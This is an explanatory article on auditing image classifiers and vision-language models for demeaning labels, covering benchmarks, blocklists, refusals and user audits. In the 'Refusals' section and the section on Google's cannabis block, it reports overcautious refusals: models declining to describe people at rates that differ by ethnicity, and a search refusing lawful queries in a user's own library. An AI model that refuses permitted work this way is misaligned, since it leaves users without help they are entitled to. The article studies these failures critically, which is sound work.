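The four groups fall in much the same order, as one would expect if the model had learned the association from captions, but with so few groups this could also be a coincidence. The table leaves out Southeast and South Asian people because the portraits have only one Asian category. Their captions contained crime words 20% and 13% more often than expected, respectively.

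To test the link for gender, the researchers took more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as *sailor* and *client*, and calculated how often pictures captioned with each word showed women rather than men. They then measured how much higher CLIP scored the word's similarity to pictures of women than to pictures of men. In a linear fit, the first measure accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in the second, depending on which pictures they used to probe the model.

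They tried the same for race and got no clear result, because too few captions linked these words to people who were not white. So there is good evidence that CLIP models learn gender associations from their captions, but only circumstantial evidence that they learn to associate *criminal* with Black men in the same way.

### Label tests on newer image models

Some developers now publish label tests with their models, and the results look much better than OpenAI's. *DINOv2* reports no animal labels on Meta's face pictures. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced a family of CLIP-style models, repeats OpenAI's test and reports that at most 0.1% of the faces in any group got a non-human label. The same models still misclassified 20.7% of the Black men in FairFace as women, so the improvement did not extend to all demeaning errors.

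Hazirbas and colleagues got a very different result with the top-five count described earlier. BLIP-2 gave mostly harmful labels to 44.5% of the pictures of people with the darkest skin and 6.7% of those of people with lighter skin. This ratio of nearly seven to one was more than twice CLIP's, although BLIP-2 did better on standard benchmarks.

The 0.1% and 44.5% figures are compatible because they come from different tests. *DataComp* uses only the model's best label from a short list that contains suitable ones, while the top-five count requires five labels, so models have to include unsuitable ones. The *DataComp* figure is closer to what a user would see, but the top-five count is more sensitive to associations that a better label normally hides.

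Two further findings suggest those associations are more than noise. For 245 of the 5,566 participants (4.4%), every video of the person produced a harmful classification, so poor lighting or an odd angle in one recording can't explain this. Face masks sharply reduced harmful labels in all the models, which suggests that the models were responding to the nose and mouth.

Newer models often come with a different fairness measure. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports "representation bias", a model's tendency to associate random objects with one gender. In one mid-sized version, it fell from 35.5% in the original SigLIP to 7.3% in SigLIP 2. This is real progress, but the measure doesn't test whether a model labels people as apes or criminals.

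*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) ranked FairFace pictures by their similarity to the word "person" in several models, including the first SigLIP and AIMv2. In AIMv2's top results, the share of pictures described as showing an Asian woman was 18.7 percentage points higher than in the whole dataset. All of these pictures show people, so some faces evidently count as better matches for the word than others. This resembles the older taggers' uneven use of the *person* tag, though it disadvantages different groups.

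### Models that write their own answers

Chat models that accept images write whole sentences, so auditors no longer have to supply a list of labels. But the recent audits still put loaded words in their questions.

In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed eight models 1,505 face pictures and asked 69 questions about each. One question asks whether the person looks more like a criminal or a law-abiding civilian. The third option, "Cannot tell", is the only answer counted as correct.

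| Model | Correct on multiple-choice legal questions | Free-text legal answers flagged as biased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% | 2.5% |
| Ovis2.5 | 84.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.8% | 6.4% |
| InternVL3 | 79.3% | 9.5% |
| CogVLM | 68.6% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 45.7% | 8.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 26.2% | 23.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 7.0% | 13.7% |

A model can score low in the first column without calling anyone a criminal, for example by wrongly answering "law-abiding civilian" every time. For an incidence-based audit, the relevant number is how often a model answers *criminal* or *suspect*. Khazaie and colleagues count such adverse answers, mainly to compare groups, and across the legal questions the average gap between races was 2.1 percentage points.

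The free-text column is closer to a search for demeaning descriptions, but another language model flagged the answers, and some questions invite stereotypes. One asks what concerns a security officer "might incorrectly have" about the person. An answer that mentions a prejudice in order to reject it could be flagged along with one that endorses it.

*Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (Panda, Yadav and Malviya, 2026) tested how a hint about disability changes a model's description of a picture. Each of 15 models described 200 photorealistic synthetic pictures of people at work or leisure, once without a hint and nine more times with a prompt saying that the person may have a particular kind of disability. In the paper's illustration, a model describes someone at a tidy desk as "withdrawn and tense" once the prompt mentions mental health.

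| Model | Added an unsupported inference | Used a stereotype | Declined, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 0.0% | 41.7% |
| Grok 4 | 36.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.1% | 2.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Open stereotypes were rare in these six models, but speculation about the person's inner life was common in five of them. The language model that judged the answers compared the two texts without the picture, so it may have counted some accurate details as speculation. As with CLIP, the result also depends on what the auditor gave the model. The pictures were not chosen to show disabilities, so a model that wrote about one was at least partly following its instructions.

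### Refusals

GPT-4o has a low rate of inference and a high rate of refusal, but refusals don't fully explain the low rate. Even if all its inferences occurred in the 58% of cases where it did not decline, the rate in those cases would be under 5%.

Refusal rates can differ between racial and ethnic groups. *VISTA* (2026) reports how often six models declined to answer questions about people in pictures. Qwen2-VL declined for 50.8% of Asian people and 35.4% of Black people, usually with a statement that one should not judge by appearance. Phi-3.5-Vision declined for 64.7% of Asian people and 49.1% of Middle Eastern people, often writing that it could not describe the person. The other four models declined at most 2.2% of the time.

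Refusals complicate the count. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers, excluding refusals, are demeaning for each group. With Qwen2-VL's refusal rates, an auditor who divides by all pictures would find 4.9% for Asian people and 6.5% for Black people, a gap caused entirely by the refusals. Dividing by the number of answers removes the gap but hides the fact that the model describes Asian people less often, so an auditor should report both figures. A refusal is also a failure in itself for someone who relies on the model to describe photographs.

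A model's refusal rate also depends on the question, so a low rate in one audit doesn't mean the rate will be low in another. GPT-4o mini refused at most 1.6% of the time in *VISTA*, but 22.3% of the time under the disability prompts.

### Which systems have been tested

Researchers have repeatedly tested CLIP and its open successors for both animal and crime labels. GPT-5.2, the newest closed model in the audits above, has a published result for questions about criminality. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 have results only for unsupported inferences about disability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, and nobody seems to have published a test of those models for demeaning pairings.

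There also appears to be no published count of how often any of these chat models compares a person to an animal. *FairLens* has no question about animals, and Panda and colleagues scored only framing related to disability. This pairing made this kind of audit famous and is well studied in models that rank labels, but it has hardly been studied in the chat models now replacing them.

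## What is lost when listed tags are removed?

When an auditor finds a listed tag in a system's output, the developer can delete the tag from the vocabulary, hide it with a blocklist, require a higher score before showing it, or retrain the model. All four can lower the count in the next audit. Deleting or blocking the tag brings the count to zero without changing what the model has learned. It also removes the tag from pictures that the tag described correctly, which can disadvantage members of the groups the developer meant to protect.

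### What each remedy does to the next count

| Remedy | What changes | Count in the next audit | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the tag | The vocabulary | Zero | No picture gets the tag, even where it fits |
| Block the word | What the product shows, or which searches it accepts | Zero | The same, and people may be unable to search for their own pictures |
| Raise the threshold | How confident the model must be | Lower | Correct tags with middling scores disappear |
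| Retrain | The model | Lower, if it works | Other tags may get worse |

A deleted tag can still influence the tags that remain. Suppose a developer deletes *man* and *woman*, but the network has learned to tell men from women and uses the difference when it chooses between *doctor* and *nurse*. An audit for gender tags will find none, but the system will still tag female doctors as *nurse*. Katzman and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when a tagger's internal features encode a social group that its developers never meant it to tag.

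Blocking has the same weakness, but the model still produces the tag before the filter removes it. The developer can therefore audit both the raw tags and the tags users see, and publish both counts, while an outsider can usually audit only the tags users see.

Facebook combined a blocklist with thresholds in its picture descriptions for blind users. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) reports that Facebook raised its usual threshold of about 80% to as much as 98% for a few sensitive concepts.

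Raising a tagger's confidence threshold can make an audit overstate how much the tagger has improved. Suppose that with a threshold of 80%, a tagger correctly applies *wheelchair* to 900 of 1,000 pictures of wheelchairs and wrongly applies it to 100 other pictures. With a threshold of 98%, it tags 400 correctly and 4 wrongly. An auditor who counts only wrong tags will report a 96% improvement, although 500 pictures have lost a correct tag. If the model is less confident about pictures of people with darker skin, those pictures will lose more correct tags than others.

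Only retraining changes the model itself, and the developer first has to find out where the error came from. Wang and colleagues compare human labels, the vision model's labels, human captions and the finished machine caption. If a demeaning word appears in the machine caption but in none of the human captions for that picture, they attribute the harm to the system rather than to those captions. (The system may still have learned the word from captions of other pictures.)

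A developer can also try to make a tagger treat groups alike, for instance by giving pictures of Black football players the same mix of tags as pictures of white players. Katzman and colleagues point out that this can deny the role that group membership plays in people's lives.

### Avoiding an insult by leaving people out

Katzman and colleagues see a direct conflict between two of the harms in their taxonomy. The obvious way to stop a tagger from reifying social groups is to remove the tags for them, but the obvious way to stop it from erasing groups is to include those tags and apply them correctly. Removing the tags leaves people unmarked, which can protect them from violence, surveillance or losing a job. Naming a group can bring recognition of injustices it has suffered, and naming a privileged group that usually goes unmentioned, such as men, can draw attention to its privilege.

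The same conflict affects tags for objects. A developer who worries that the tagger will misuse *menorah* can delete the tag, but pictures of menorahs then go without it while Christian objects keep their tags. Katzman and colleagues count this as erasing Judaism.

If a developer's only target is a low count of listed tags, deleting tags will always be the best way to meet it. An auditor who also lists the tags that should appear can report how many of them a fix has removed.

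### What Facebook left out of its descriptions

The loss is easiest to see in alt text, because a blind reader may have no other way to learn what a picture shows. For its 2016 system, Facebook had 30 people pick out the prominent things in a random set of photographs, and took the 200 most frequent concepts as candidates. It then removed 103 of them, including gender words, "fuzzy" adjectives such as *young* and *happy*, and concepts that are hard for software to learn, such as *landmark*, but kept *baby*, *child*, *beard* and *jewelry*.

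Facebook was cautious because its researchers worried about pairings such as *horse* on a person, and they cited the "gorillas" error. A blind user who cannot check a wrong tag might also make an embarrassing comment on a friend's photograph. The researchers tried attaching a confidence level to every tag, but users found this cumbersome, so each description began with "Image may contain" instead.

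The results were often useless. For a 2017 exhibition, the artist Lior Zalmanson ran famous photographs through the system. It described John F. Kennedy riding through Dallas moments before his assassination as "Ten people, car". Policy was only partly responsible, since the system could produce only a list of tags, and adding *man* and *woman* would not have identified the president.

Hanley and colleagues compare Facebook with two American museums that write alt text by hand, the Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York and the Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago. Cooper Hewitt's general rule is that anything a sighted visitor can see should be shared with those who can't. Its guidelines call for describing skin tone and physical disabilities, and for naming gender where it is "clearly performed and/or verifiable". The Chicago museum uses *person* unless gender is both evident and verifiable.

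Museums can ask questions and take their time. The Chicago museum has about 2,500 works, while Facebook was receiving 350 million pictures a day. But Hanley and colleagues don't think the difference between people and software explains everything, because a careful curator can also put someone in a category that the person rejects.

There are three separate reasons to doubt a tag: the model may be inaccurate, the category may be unclear or not visible, or the tag may not matter in this picture. A higher confidence threshold addresses only the first. A Facebook representative said that the system might name someone's race if it was confident enough, but a model can be 98% confident about something that can't be determined from appearance. *Wheelchair* is an easier case because software can recognise wheelchairs and people agree on what they are. But whether to mention one still depends on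 the picture, so it can't be decided by a setting for the whole product.

### What blind people want to know

For *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen reader users who were also people of colour, non-binary or transgender. The interviewees therefore both read image descriptions and were likely to be harmed by bad ones.

Nineteen people wanted to know what others looked like when a conversation was about identity. One, a Black deafblind man, had disagreed online with an activist who told him he was behaving like a typical man talking to a woman. He had not known that she was a woman. Others wanted to know who appeared in films and advertisements, or whether anyone in a new group was like them. One woman learned that her colleague was Black only from a remark about unequal pay, and thought they might have talked about such things sooner if she had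 known.

They did not want this information in every description. Some feared that mentioning race each time would give it more weight than it has for someone glancing at a picture. Only three regularly, though not always, included their race, gender and disabilities when they described photographs of themselves for friends.

When the describer can't ask the person in the picture, 24 of the 25 people preferred words for visible details to words for identities: skin tone instead of race, clothes and hair instead of gender, a white cane instead of *blind*. This suggests that many listed tags would be better replaced with visible details than deleted, much as *happy* can be replaced with *smiling*. Readers can then decide whether to infer gender, as sighted people can.

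The replacement has drawbacks too. Some interviewees found skin-tone words crude, and one pointed out that "medium skin tone" means little to someone who has never perceived colour. A few transgender and non-binary people wanted describers to state their gender correctly, as a form of recognition. Hanley and colleagues add that a sparse description can mislead. If the only tags are *person* and *red nail polish*, readers may rely on the nail polish far more than anyone looking at the picture would.

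Opinions differed more when software wrote the descriptions. Six people wanted AI descriptions of appearance released despite the risk of errors, nine wanted companies to fix certain problems first, and ten doubted that such descriptions were appropriate at all. Several already used Microsoft's Seeing AI, which guesses age and gender. It had described one person, who is neither a man nor a woman, as a happy 35-year-old woman and as a 50-year-old man. Some laughed at such results with friends, while others, especially transgender and non-binary people, found them hurtful.

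Bennett and colleagues recruited through leaders of activist groups and acknowledge that the people they reached were unusually comfortable talking about identity, so the 24 out of 25 is not an estimate for blind people in general. It is stronger evidence that people whom a tag might insult do not always want it removed.

Developers of captioning systems often say their work is for blind users, but Wang and colleagues found that the usual training data suits those users poorly. The captions in the two datasets they studied contained no proper names, and some included needless phrases like "picture of", which alt-text guidelines advise against.

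Chat models can be told how to describe people, a remedy that fixed vocabularies did not allow. Panda and colleagues also tried their disability prompt with an added request for a factual, neutral description without assumptions or character judgements. This request targets speculation but leaves the model free to mention a wheelchair. Because they scored the descriptions from the text alone, they could catch an added stereotype but would probably miss an omitted wheelchair.

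### Tumblr's adult content ban

Removing a problematic type of image requires software that can recognise it, and the software's mistakes can also erase people. Katzman and colleagues give the blogging site Tumblr as their example. In November 2018, Apple removed Tumblr from its App Store over child pornography. Weeks later, Tumblr announced that it would ban adult content from 17 December and use a classifier to enforce the ban.

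Tumblr's ban on adult content allowed written erotica and nudity in sculptures and illustrations, but not photographs of genitals, Fortune (2018) reported. The classifier also flagged posts that the ban did not cover, including fully clothed selfies, whales and Tumblr's own announcement of the policy, according to *Nipples, memes, and algorithmic failure* (Pilipets and Paasonen, 2020). It flagged drawings of a boot scrubber, a tyre and troll socks posted by a law professor who blogged about design patents, according to EFF's *What Tumblr's Ban on 'Adult Content' Actually Did*.

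Meanwhile, automated accounts advertising pornography kept operating. Many posted pictures of clothed women with links to other sites, so an image classifier had nothing explicit to detect. An auditor who searched only for explicit pictures would have missed these accounts and had no reason to count the whales.

The ban badly hurt queer communities that had used Tumblr for a decade. Quartz argued that the sexual images they shared, including fan art and selfies, showed young LGBTQ people a side of themselves that other media rarely depict. Tumblr also removed the hashtag #NSFW from its search options. Pilipets and Paasonen explain that people on Tumblr used the hashtag more to find each other than as a warning. Artists, sex workers and LGBTQ users began moving to other sites, and Tumblr's traffic fell by nearly 30% in three months.

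The evidence does not include an error rate. Pilipets and Paasonen studied 7,306 posts found by searching for terms such as *censorship* and *tumblr purge*, so their collection shows what people complained about, not how often the classifier was wrong. New York City's human rights commission investigated and said the ban had disproportionately affected LGBTQ users. Engadget's *Tumblr will review its moderation algorithms after a porn ban-related settlement* reports that Tumblr agreed to have an expert check its algorithms for bias and to re-examine about 3,000 successful appeals. These appeals are useful for finding errors because Tumblr had already reversed the decisions, but they leave out everyone who left without appealing.

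Before the ban, Tumblr had a milder remedy that let users mark their own blogs as containing occasional or substantial nudity and let other people filter those blogs out. PhoneArena's *Tumblr rolls out post filter that accidentally hides LGBTQ+ content, apologizes* explains how this also went wrong. The filter worked on whole blogs, so when someone marked a blog because of a few pictures, it hid every harmless post too. Labels on individual posts would have avoided much of this without a ban.

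### Words that depend on who is speaking

Some words, such as *queer*, are insults when outsiders use them and ordinary self-descriptions within a group. Bennett and colleagues interviewed a blind person, Jay, who came across such a word in a post. A sighted friend could tell that the writer was a person of colour and that the use was fine. Without that information, Jay would probably have challenged the writer.

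A tagger is in a worse position than Jay, because it belongs to no group and usually has no information about what the person in the picture would accept. There is a good case for never letting it choose such a word on its own. That case does not justify removing the word from captions that people write about themselves, or blocking searches for it. Someone who has captioned an album "queer prom" should be able to find it.

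People differ in which words they find respectful. One interviewee was proud to be blind and autistic but spoke differently about having chronic illnesses. Interviewees wanted to be described in their own words wherever possible, and some suggested letting sites use details that people had chosen to put in their profiles. Sites could then keep identity words without relying on a model to infer them.

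### Google's block on cannabis searches

Word blocks can also cover terms that are not insults. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (7 August 2026) reported that Ask Photos, the Gemini-based search, refused to look for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints" in a user's own library. The user who complained lived where cannabis is legal. Searches for "beer", "alcohol" and "cigarette" worked.

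Searching for "hemp" also brought up the user's pictures of cannabis flowers. The app could evidently still find the pictures, and Google had blocked only some of the words for them. An auditor can easily try a synonym to tell a blocked word from a model that can't recognise something.

Android Authority suspects that Gemini's safety rules treat a search like a chatbot request. This would not explain why the older classic search also failed, but the evidence for that failure is one user's account. The article includes no explanation from Google.

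The block on *gorilla* prevents a specific and serious insult, but it is hard to see whom the cannabis block protects, since people are searching their own pictures and the search does not label anybody. The blocked words also have other meanings, so the block could affect a gardener searching for weeds or a carpenter searching for joints.

### When removal is the right choice

Katzman and colleagues suggest that the answer depends partly on what the system is for. Developers of a tagger for social media might remove tags to avoid stereotyping or demeaning people, while developers of a tagger for blind users might decide that erasing groups is worse than getting some tags wrong.

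Users lose the least when the removed word has no good use as an automatic tag. Nobody needs automatic tags that are slurs or that describe a stranger as *sexy*, so a developer can delete such tags from any product. It is also reasonable to delete unrequested tags that appear in public. If a photo site stops adding *woman* to strangers' portraits, sighted viewers lose little because they can see the portrait, and some people avoid being publicly mislabeled.

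When a person searches a private photo library, they have chosen the word themselves, so refusing the search needs a stronger reason than the word's presence on a list. A sensible default is to keep doubtful words out of automatic albums and suggestions but accept them as searches. A search for *gorilla* could still return a picture of a friend, so the developer would have to test for that before lifting the block.

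For blind users, the best default is probably to describe visible details and let people ask for more. Facebook later let users expand a description, because they wanted more detail about friends and family than about strangers. People in the pictures also need some control. All but one of the people Bennett and colleagues interviewed thought AI descriptions would be ethical only if people could decide how the software describes them and opt out of the analysis.

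## Why can no list be complete, and how do auditors find what it misses?

There are far more possible pairings of tags and images than anyone can review. Auditors can also miss many harmful pairings because they don't know the relevant history, or because they wrote the list before a new word or object became common. Katzman and colleagues therefore think even an auditor with extensive background knowledge probably couldn't list every problem in advance. Auditors can find some of the missing ones by collecting complaints from users, running contests or comparing several models, but someone still has to decide where to look.

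### Too many pairings to read

Suppose a tagger uses ImageNet's 21,841 labels as its vocabulary, and an auditor sorts the world's photographs into just 100 types, such as weddings, hospital wards and portraits of old men. The number of pairings to judge is:

$$21{,}841 \times 100 = 2{,}184{,}100$$

At a minute each, this would take one person about 36,400 hours, or 18 years of full-time work.

A minute per pairing may be too long. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023), raters took an average of 5.6 seconds to decide whether a label fitted a picture. At that speed, one person could judge all the pairings in about 3,400 hours. But those raters only had to say whether a picture showed, for instance, a bird. Deciding whether *bird* could insult the people in some type of photograph is harder, and because people disagree about offence, the auditor would want several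 opinions on each pairing.

A hundred types of image is also far too few. An auditor who describes pictures by six skin tones, 1,000 objects a person might be holding and 50 settings has 300,000 types and about 6.6 billion pairings.

Tags can also be harmful in combination. *Headscarf* and *explosive* may each be acceptable alone, but a street photograph that gets both because of one woman's clothes repeats a stereotype about Muslims. The number of possible pairs of tags, before the auditor considers any images, is:

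$$\frac{21{,}841 \times 21{,}840}{2} \approx 238.5 \text{ million}$$

Grouping the tags makes the job manageable. If the auditor sorts the vocabulary into 200 groups, such as animals, weapons and sports equipment, there are only 20,000 pairings of a group with an image type, and one person could judge them in two months. But this works only if the same judgment is right for every tag in a group and every picture in a type. Tagging a picture of a metal gate as playground equipment, for example, is usually a harmless mistake, but not always.

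### Insults that depend on history and place

One of the concentration camp photographs that Flickr mislabelled in 2015 showed a gate at Dachau, according to The Independent's *Flickr’s auto-tagging feature goes awry, accidentally tags black people as apes*. Flickr's software tagged it *jungle gym*, perhaps because the bars looked like a climbing frame. The tag is offensive because of what happened at Dachau, and someone who doesn't recognise the gate can't learn that history from its shape.

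An auditor who has listed places of atrocity as a type of image must still find photographs of them. Software can't easily do this, since a camp gate may look much like a factory gate. Flickr was also slower to correct the tags on photographs of camps. When CNN reported on the errors, the company had already corrected the *ape* tags on two portraits, but the tags on the camp photographs were still there.

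Local history can also make a word demeaning. Wang and colleagues included *boys* for Black men in their search for demeaning captions, citing the American employment discrimination case Hithon v. Tyson Foods. An auditor from a country without that history might see only a small error about age. Likewise, an American team will miss insults that are obvious in India or Brazil.

### Language that changes

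An auditor who borrows a word list assumes that the list is complete, up to date and free of irrelevant words. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that all three assumptions can be wrong, especially for words about identity, which change continuously. Part of their list came from WordNet, which was already decades old.

New insults often reuse ordinary words. In the late 2010s, Americans began using the name *Karen* to mock white women they considered entitled. No list from 2010 would have included it, and even now an auditor can't simply ban it, because a caption may correctly name someone called Karen.

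### The right entry but the wrong pictures

An audit can miss a problem that is on its list if no test picture triggers it. Kayser-Bril (April 2020) reported in *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises* that Google's tagging service had applied the tag *gun* to a photograph of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer. A similar photograph of a light-skinned person got the tag *electronic device*.

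The stereotype linking Black people with weapons is old, so an auditor could have listed *gun* as a problem tag for pictures of unarmed Black people years before the COVID-19 pandemic. But the test pictures would probably not have included anyone holding an infrared thermometer, which is shaped rather like a pistol and became a common sight only during the pandemic.

The two photographs differed in more than skin colour, so they are weak evidence by themselves. In a second comparison, Kayser-Bril used a single picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer. Google's service labelled it *gun*, but after he put a light overlay on the skin, it returned *tool*. This is better evidence that skin colour mattered, although the overlay also changed the contrast between the hand and the object, and the comparison used only one hand.

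Google apologised and called the result "unacceptable", but said it had found "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". It had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones. That doesn't rule out such bias, because a tagger can make an error with every skin tone and still make it more often with one. Testing for this would mean photographing many hands of each skin tone holding the same thermometers and counting the *gun* labels.

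Standard research datasets have similar gaps. Wang and colleagues found no particularly surprising harms in their captions, but warn that this may be because of the pictures they used. If the COCO dataset has no pictures of some scene, a test on COCO can't show how the system would describe that scene. COCO's annotators outlined 80 types of object, which don't include guns or thermometers.

### Sentences instead of tags

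A captioning system or chat model can combine words into more sentences than anyone could check, and some are insulting without containing any bad words. For example, a caption might describe a Black man as "surprisingly well dressed for a man in this neighbourhood".

An acceptable word can also become demeaning when it is used as a different part of speech. Wang and colleagues searched for *female* used as a noun, as in "the female walked into the room", because this reduces a woman to one characteristic. The adjective is usually fine, so they needed software to identify the part of speech, and it sometimes made mistakes. They found no uses of the noun in the system's captions for COCO, but 33 in the captions that people had written for the same pictures.

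The system probably did better than people because its captions were less varied. It also did better on the lists of demeaning words, which appeared in 58 of the human captions and none of the system's (COCO has five human captions for each picture, so the two counts are not directly comparable). Today's chat models write much more varied text than the 2022 captioner did, so they can insult someone in more ways that nobody has listed.

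Captions also involve choices about what to mention. Wang and colleagues give the example of a system that mentions a paintbrush only when a light-skinned person is holding it. No single caption would be false or rude, so an auditor would have to compare many captions to notice the pattern.

### Tags that are missing

A search for forbidden tags won't reveal that a tagger has words for Christian objects but no *menorah*. A second list, of tags that ought to appear, will have gaps too, because someone who remembers *menorah* may forget *diya*, the oil lamp that Hindus light at Diwali.

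Auditors can avoid writing the second list by comparing the system's output with human labels for the same pictures. Wang and colleagues did this to look for people missing from the captions. In COCO pictures where people filled more than 10% of the frame, they counted how often the caption mentioned nobody. The rates for people with darker and lighter skin differed by 1.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.6, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

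The method depends on the human labels. For Conceptual Captions, the researchers had only human captions to compare with, and some apparent omissions were false alarms. One human caption referred to the person who had posted the picture but wasn't in it. Another described an abstract painting in which viewers may disagree about whether there is a person.

### Audits by ordinary users

Users found the *gorillas* label in Google Photos, the camp tags on Flickr and Facebook's "Primates" prompt. Researchers call this "everyday algorithm auditing". Someone notices a bad result while using a product and posts it, others try to reproduce it, and the company may respond.

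Twitter users did this with the software that cropped pictures for previews. Some suspected that it favoured white faces over Black ones, so they posted test images, compared results and argued over counter-examples. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) cite this case in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, which studies how people without technical training find such problems.

The researchers recruited 23 people from varied backgrounds and watched each one search Google Images for harmful results during an interview of about an hour. The participants then kept a diary for two weeks, reporting harmful behaviour they came across or went looking for in any system. Finally, the researchers invited them to workshops to discuss some of the reports.

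The diaries contained 160 reports with supporting evidence. The reports concerned gender, race, sexual orientation, class, age, body type, disability, religion and politics, sometimes several of these together. The researchers paid participants $5 a report for up to six reports each, or at most 138 reports in total, so participants submitted at least 22 without pay. The reports covered many kinds of software, so they show what users can find but not how common such problems are in taggers.

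Participants' own experience of bias strongly guided where they searched and how they interpreted the results. The main advantage of user audits is that people notice insults that an expert from another background would not think to test. But a problem may go unnoticed if the people who would recognise it aren't taking part. The researchers invited every man who filled in the recruitment form but still had half as many men as women, and nobody who volunteered described themselves as "very conservative".

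DeVos and colleagues also found that discussing cases in a group was invaluable. One person often can't tell whether an odd result is a pattern or an accident, but others can try the same search or offer another explanation.

Users on the open web are harder to coordinate than paid participants. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) points out that they may have no explicit goal, or may not share one. Nobody records how many pictures these users looked at without finding a problem, so an error rate cannot be calculated from their posts.

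In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) try to make such searches more systematic. They argue that expert audits test only the hypotheses experts think of, and built a tool that helps non-technical users form a hypothesis, gather evidence for it across a whole system and report the results. Such a tool could provide the counts that scattered posts lack.

However, users can audit only what they can see. They can spot a wrong tag in their own photo album, but not one that a company uses internally to rank pictures. User audits also come late, because they usually start only after someone has been insulted.

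### A contest for mistakes that models don't know they make

To look for mistakes before users encounter them, a developer can invite people to try to make the system fail. CATS4ML, a contest that ran from January to April 2021, asked people to find pictures that image classifiers were likely to get wrong. Parrish and colleagues at Google describe it in a 2023 paper.

The pictures came from Open Images, a dataset of about 9 million images with 20,000 possible labels assigned by software. Contestants looked through images for 23 of those labels and submitted the ones they thought a machine would misclassify. Ten people took part and submitted 10,668 different image-label pairs.

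The researchers checked the submissions by collecting 19 ratings of each pair from raters in the United States, India and Canada. Two researchers examined about a fifth of the pairs to work out why models fail. A second group of raters then judged 8,326 pairs on which a model had disagreed with most of the first raters or the first raters had disagreed with one another. These made up 78% of the submissions, so the contestants were evidently good at finding difficult pictures.

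The combined ratings show how hard some pictures were for people too:

| Label | Pairs submitted | Clearly fits | Clearly doesn't fit | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Muffin* | 539 | 19 | 428 | 92 |
| *Chopsticks* | 877 | 108 | 702 | 67 |
| *Bird* | 2,781 | 1,305 | 43 | 1,433 |
| *Coach* | 215 | 9 | 19 | 187 |
| All 23 labels | 10,668 | 4,300 | 2,264 | 4,104 |

The muffins are the clearest success, because raters firmly rejected the label for four in five of the submitted pictures. Contestants had picked the pictures for looking difficult, so this share is not an error rate for muffins in general. At the other extreme, raters could not agree on 87% of the pictures for *coach*, which can mean a trainer or a bus.

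The contest would not have found the errors that concern most auditors in this field, because the organisers deliberately chose uncontroversial labels. The 23 labels also make up only about 0.1% of the vocabulary. A contest with *gun*, *ape* and *prisoner* among its labels might find demeaning pairings, but the organisers would have to ask people to look for insults and pay others to check what they found.

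The researchers' categories of error may be more useful than the individual mistakes. They include relying too much on the background, failing on artistic depictions and confusing objects of similar shape. The thermometer belongs in the last category, and the Dachau gate probably does too. An auditor could therefore start from a harmful tag and list harmless objects that resemble the thing it names. For *gun*, these would include drills, hairdryers and barcode scanners.

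Contests could also give a rough idea of how many problems remain, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two people search independently, one finds 40 problems and the other 50, and 20 are the same. The estimated total is:

$$\frac{40 \times 50}{20} = 100$$

Together the two searchers have found 70 problems, which leaves about 30 still to be found. This estimate will usually be too low, because both searchers tend to find the obvious problems and miss the obscure ones. If they come from similar backgrounds, as members of many audit teams do, the overlap will make their list look much more complete than it is.

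### Searching near a known failure

Once someone has found one failure, software can look for others like it. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) introduces one such tool, AdaVision. A user describes a topic, such as "a person holding a thermometer", and the tool retrieves matching pictures to test the model on. It then searches again using both the topic and pictures it has already found, so that the next batch can concentrate on the area where the model failed.

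CLIP turns both text and images into numbers, so the software can combine the numbers for the phrase with the numbers for a failed picture and look for images close to the result. In the thermometer case, the search might start to return pictures of dark hands holding white plastic objects, even if the auditor had never thought of that as a type of image.

The researchers compared AdaVision with an ordinary search over 12 topics, retrieving 100 pictures for each. AdaVision found significantly more failures, mainly because once it had a few, it quickly found others. Training the models on these failures improved their performance on those topics.

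This is a good way to learn how far a known problem extends, but it is less suited to discovering a completely new one. Someone has to suggest the topic and recognise the first failure. The picture collection must also contain the relevant scene, and CLIP has to place that scene near the search, which it may not do if it shares the bias the auditor is trying to find.

### Asking a language model for ideas

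A language model can help with the starting topics. An auditor could ask it, for each tag in the vocabulary, which kinds of photograph would make the tag insulting. This takes 21,841 questions instead of 2.18 million judgements, and the model can answer them overnight. People would then review the suggestions and collect pictures to test them.

Language models already write parts of other audits. *VISTA*, the audit whose refusal rates appeared earlier, used Claude 4.5 Opus to write questions about pictures. Two researchers reviewed all 190 questions and replaced only four for leading or loaded wording. But writing neutral questions is easier than finding unknown insults, so this result is weak evidence about how many real problems a model would think of.

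Problems that users discovered after the model's training ended would be a fairer test of the idea than past surprises such as the tag *gorilla* on pictures of Black people, a case that appears many times in any current model's training data. A model can draw only on associations that someone has written about, so it will probably be weakest on insults specific to small communities and on objects that have only just appeared.

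### Comparing models with one another

*VISTA* starts without a list of forbidden words. It gives the same pictures and questions to several models and looks for one that answers very consistently but differently from the rest.

The researchers chose 19 topics, including five racial or ethnic groups, four companies and issues such as vaccination. For each topic they made ten synthetic images and paired each image with ten questions. Six models answered each image-question pair ten times, which gave 19,000 answers per model. Another language model then grouped the answers to each question by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implied the other.

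A model gets a high confidence score if its own answers mostly fall in one group. With $k$ answers per question, the score is:

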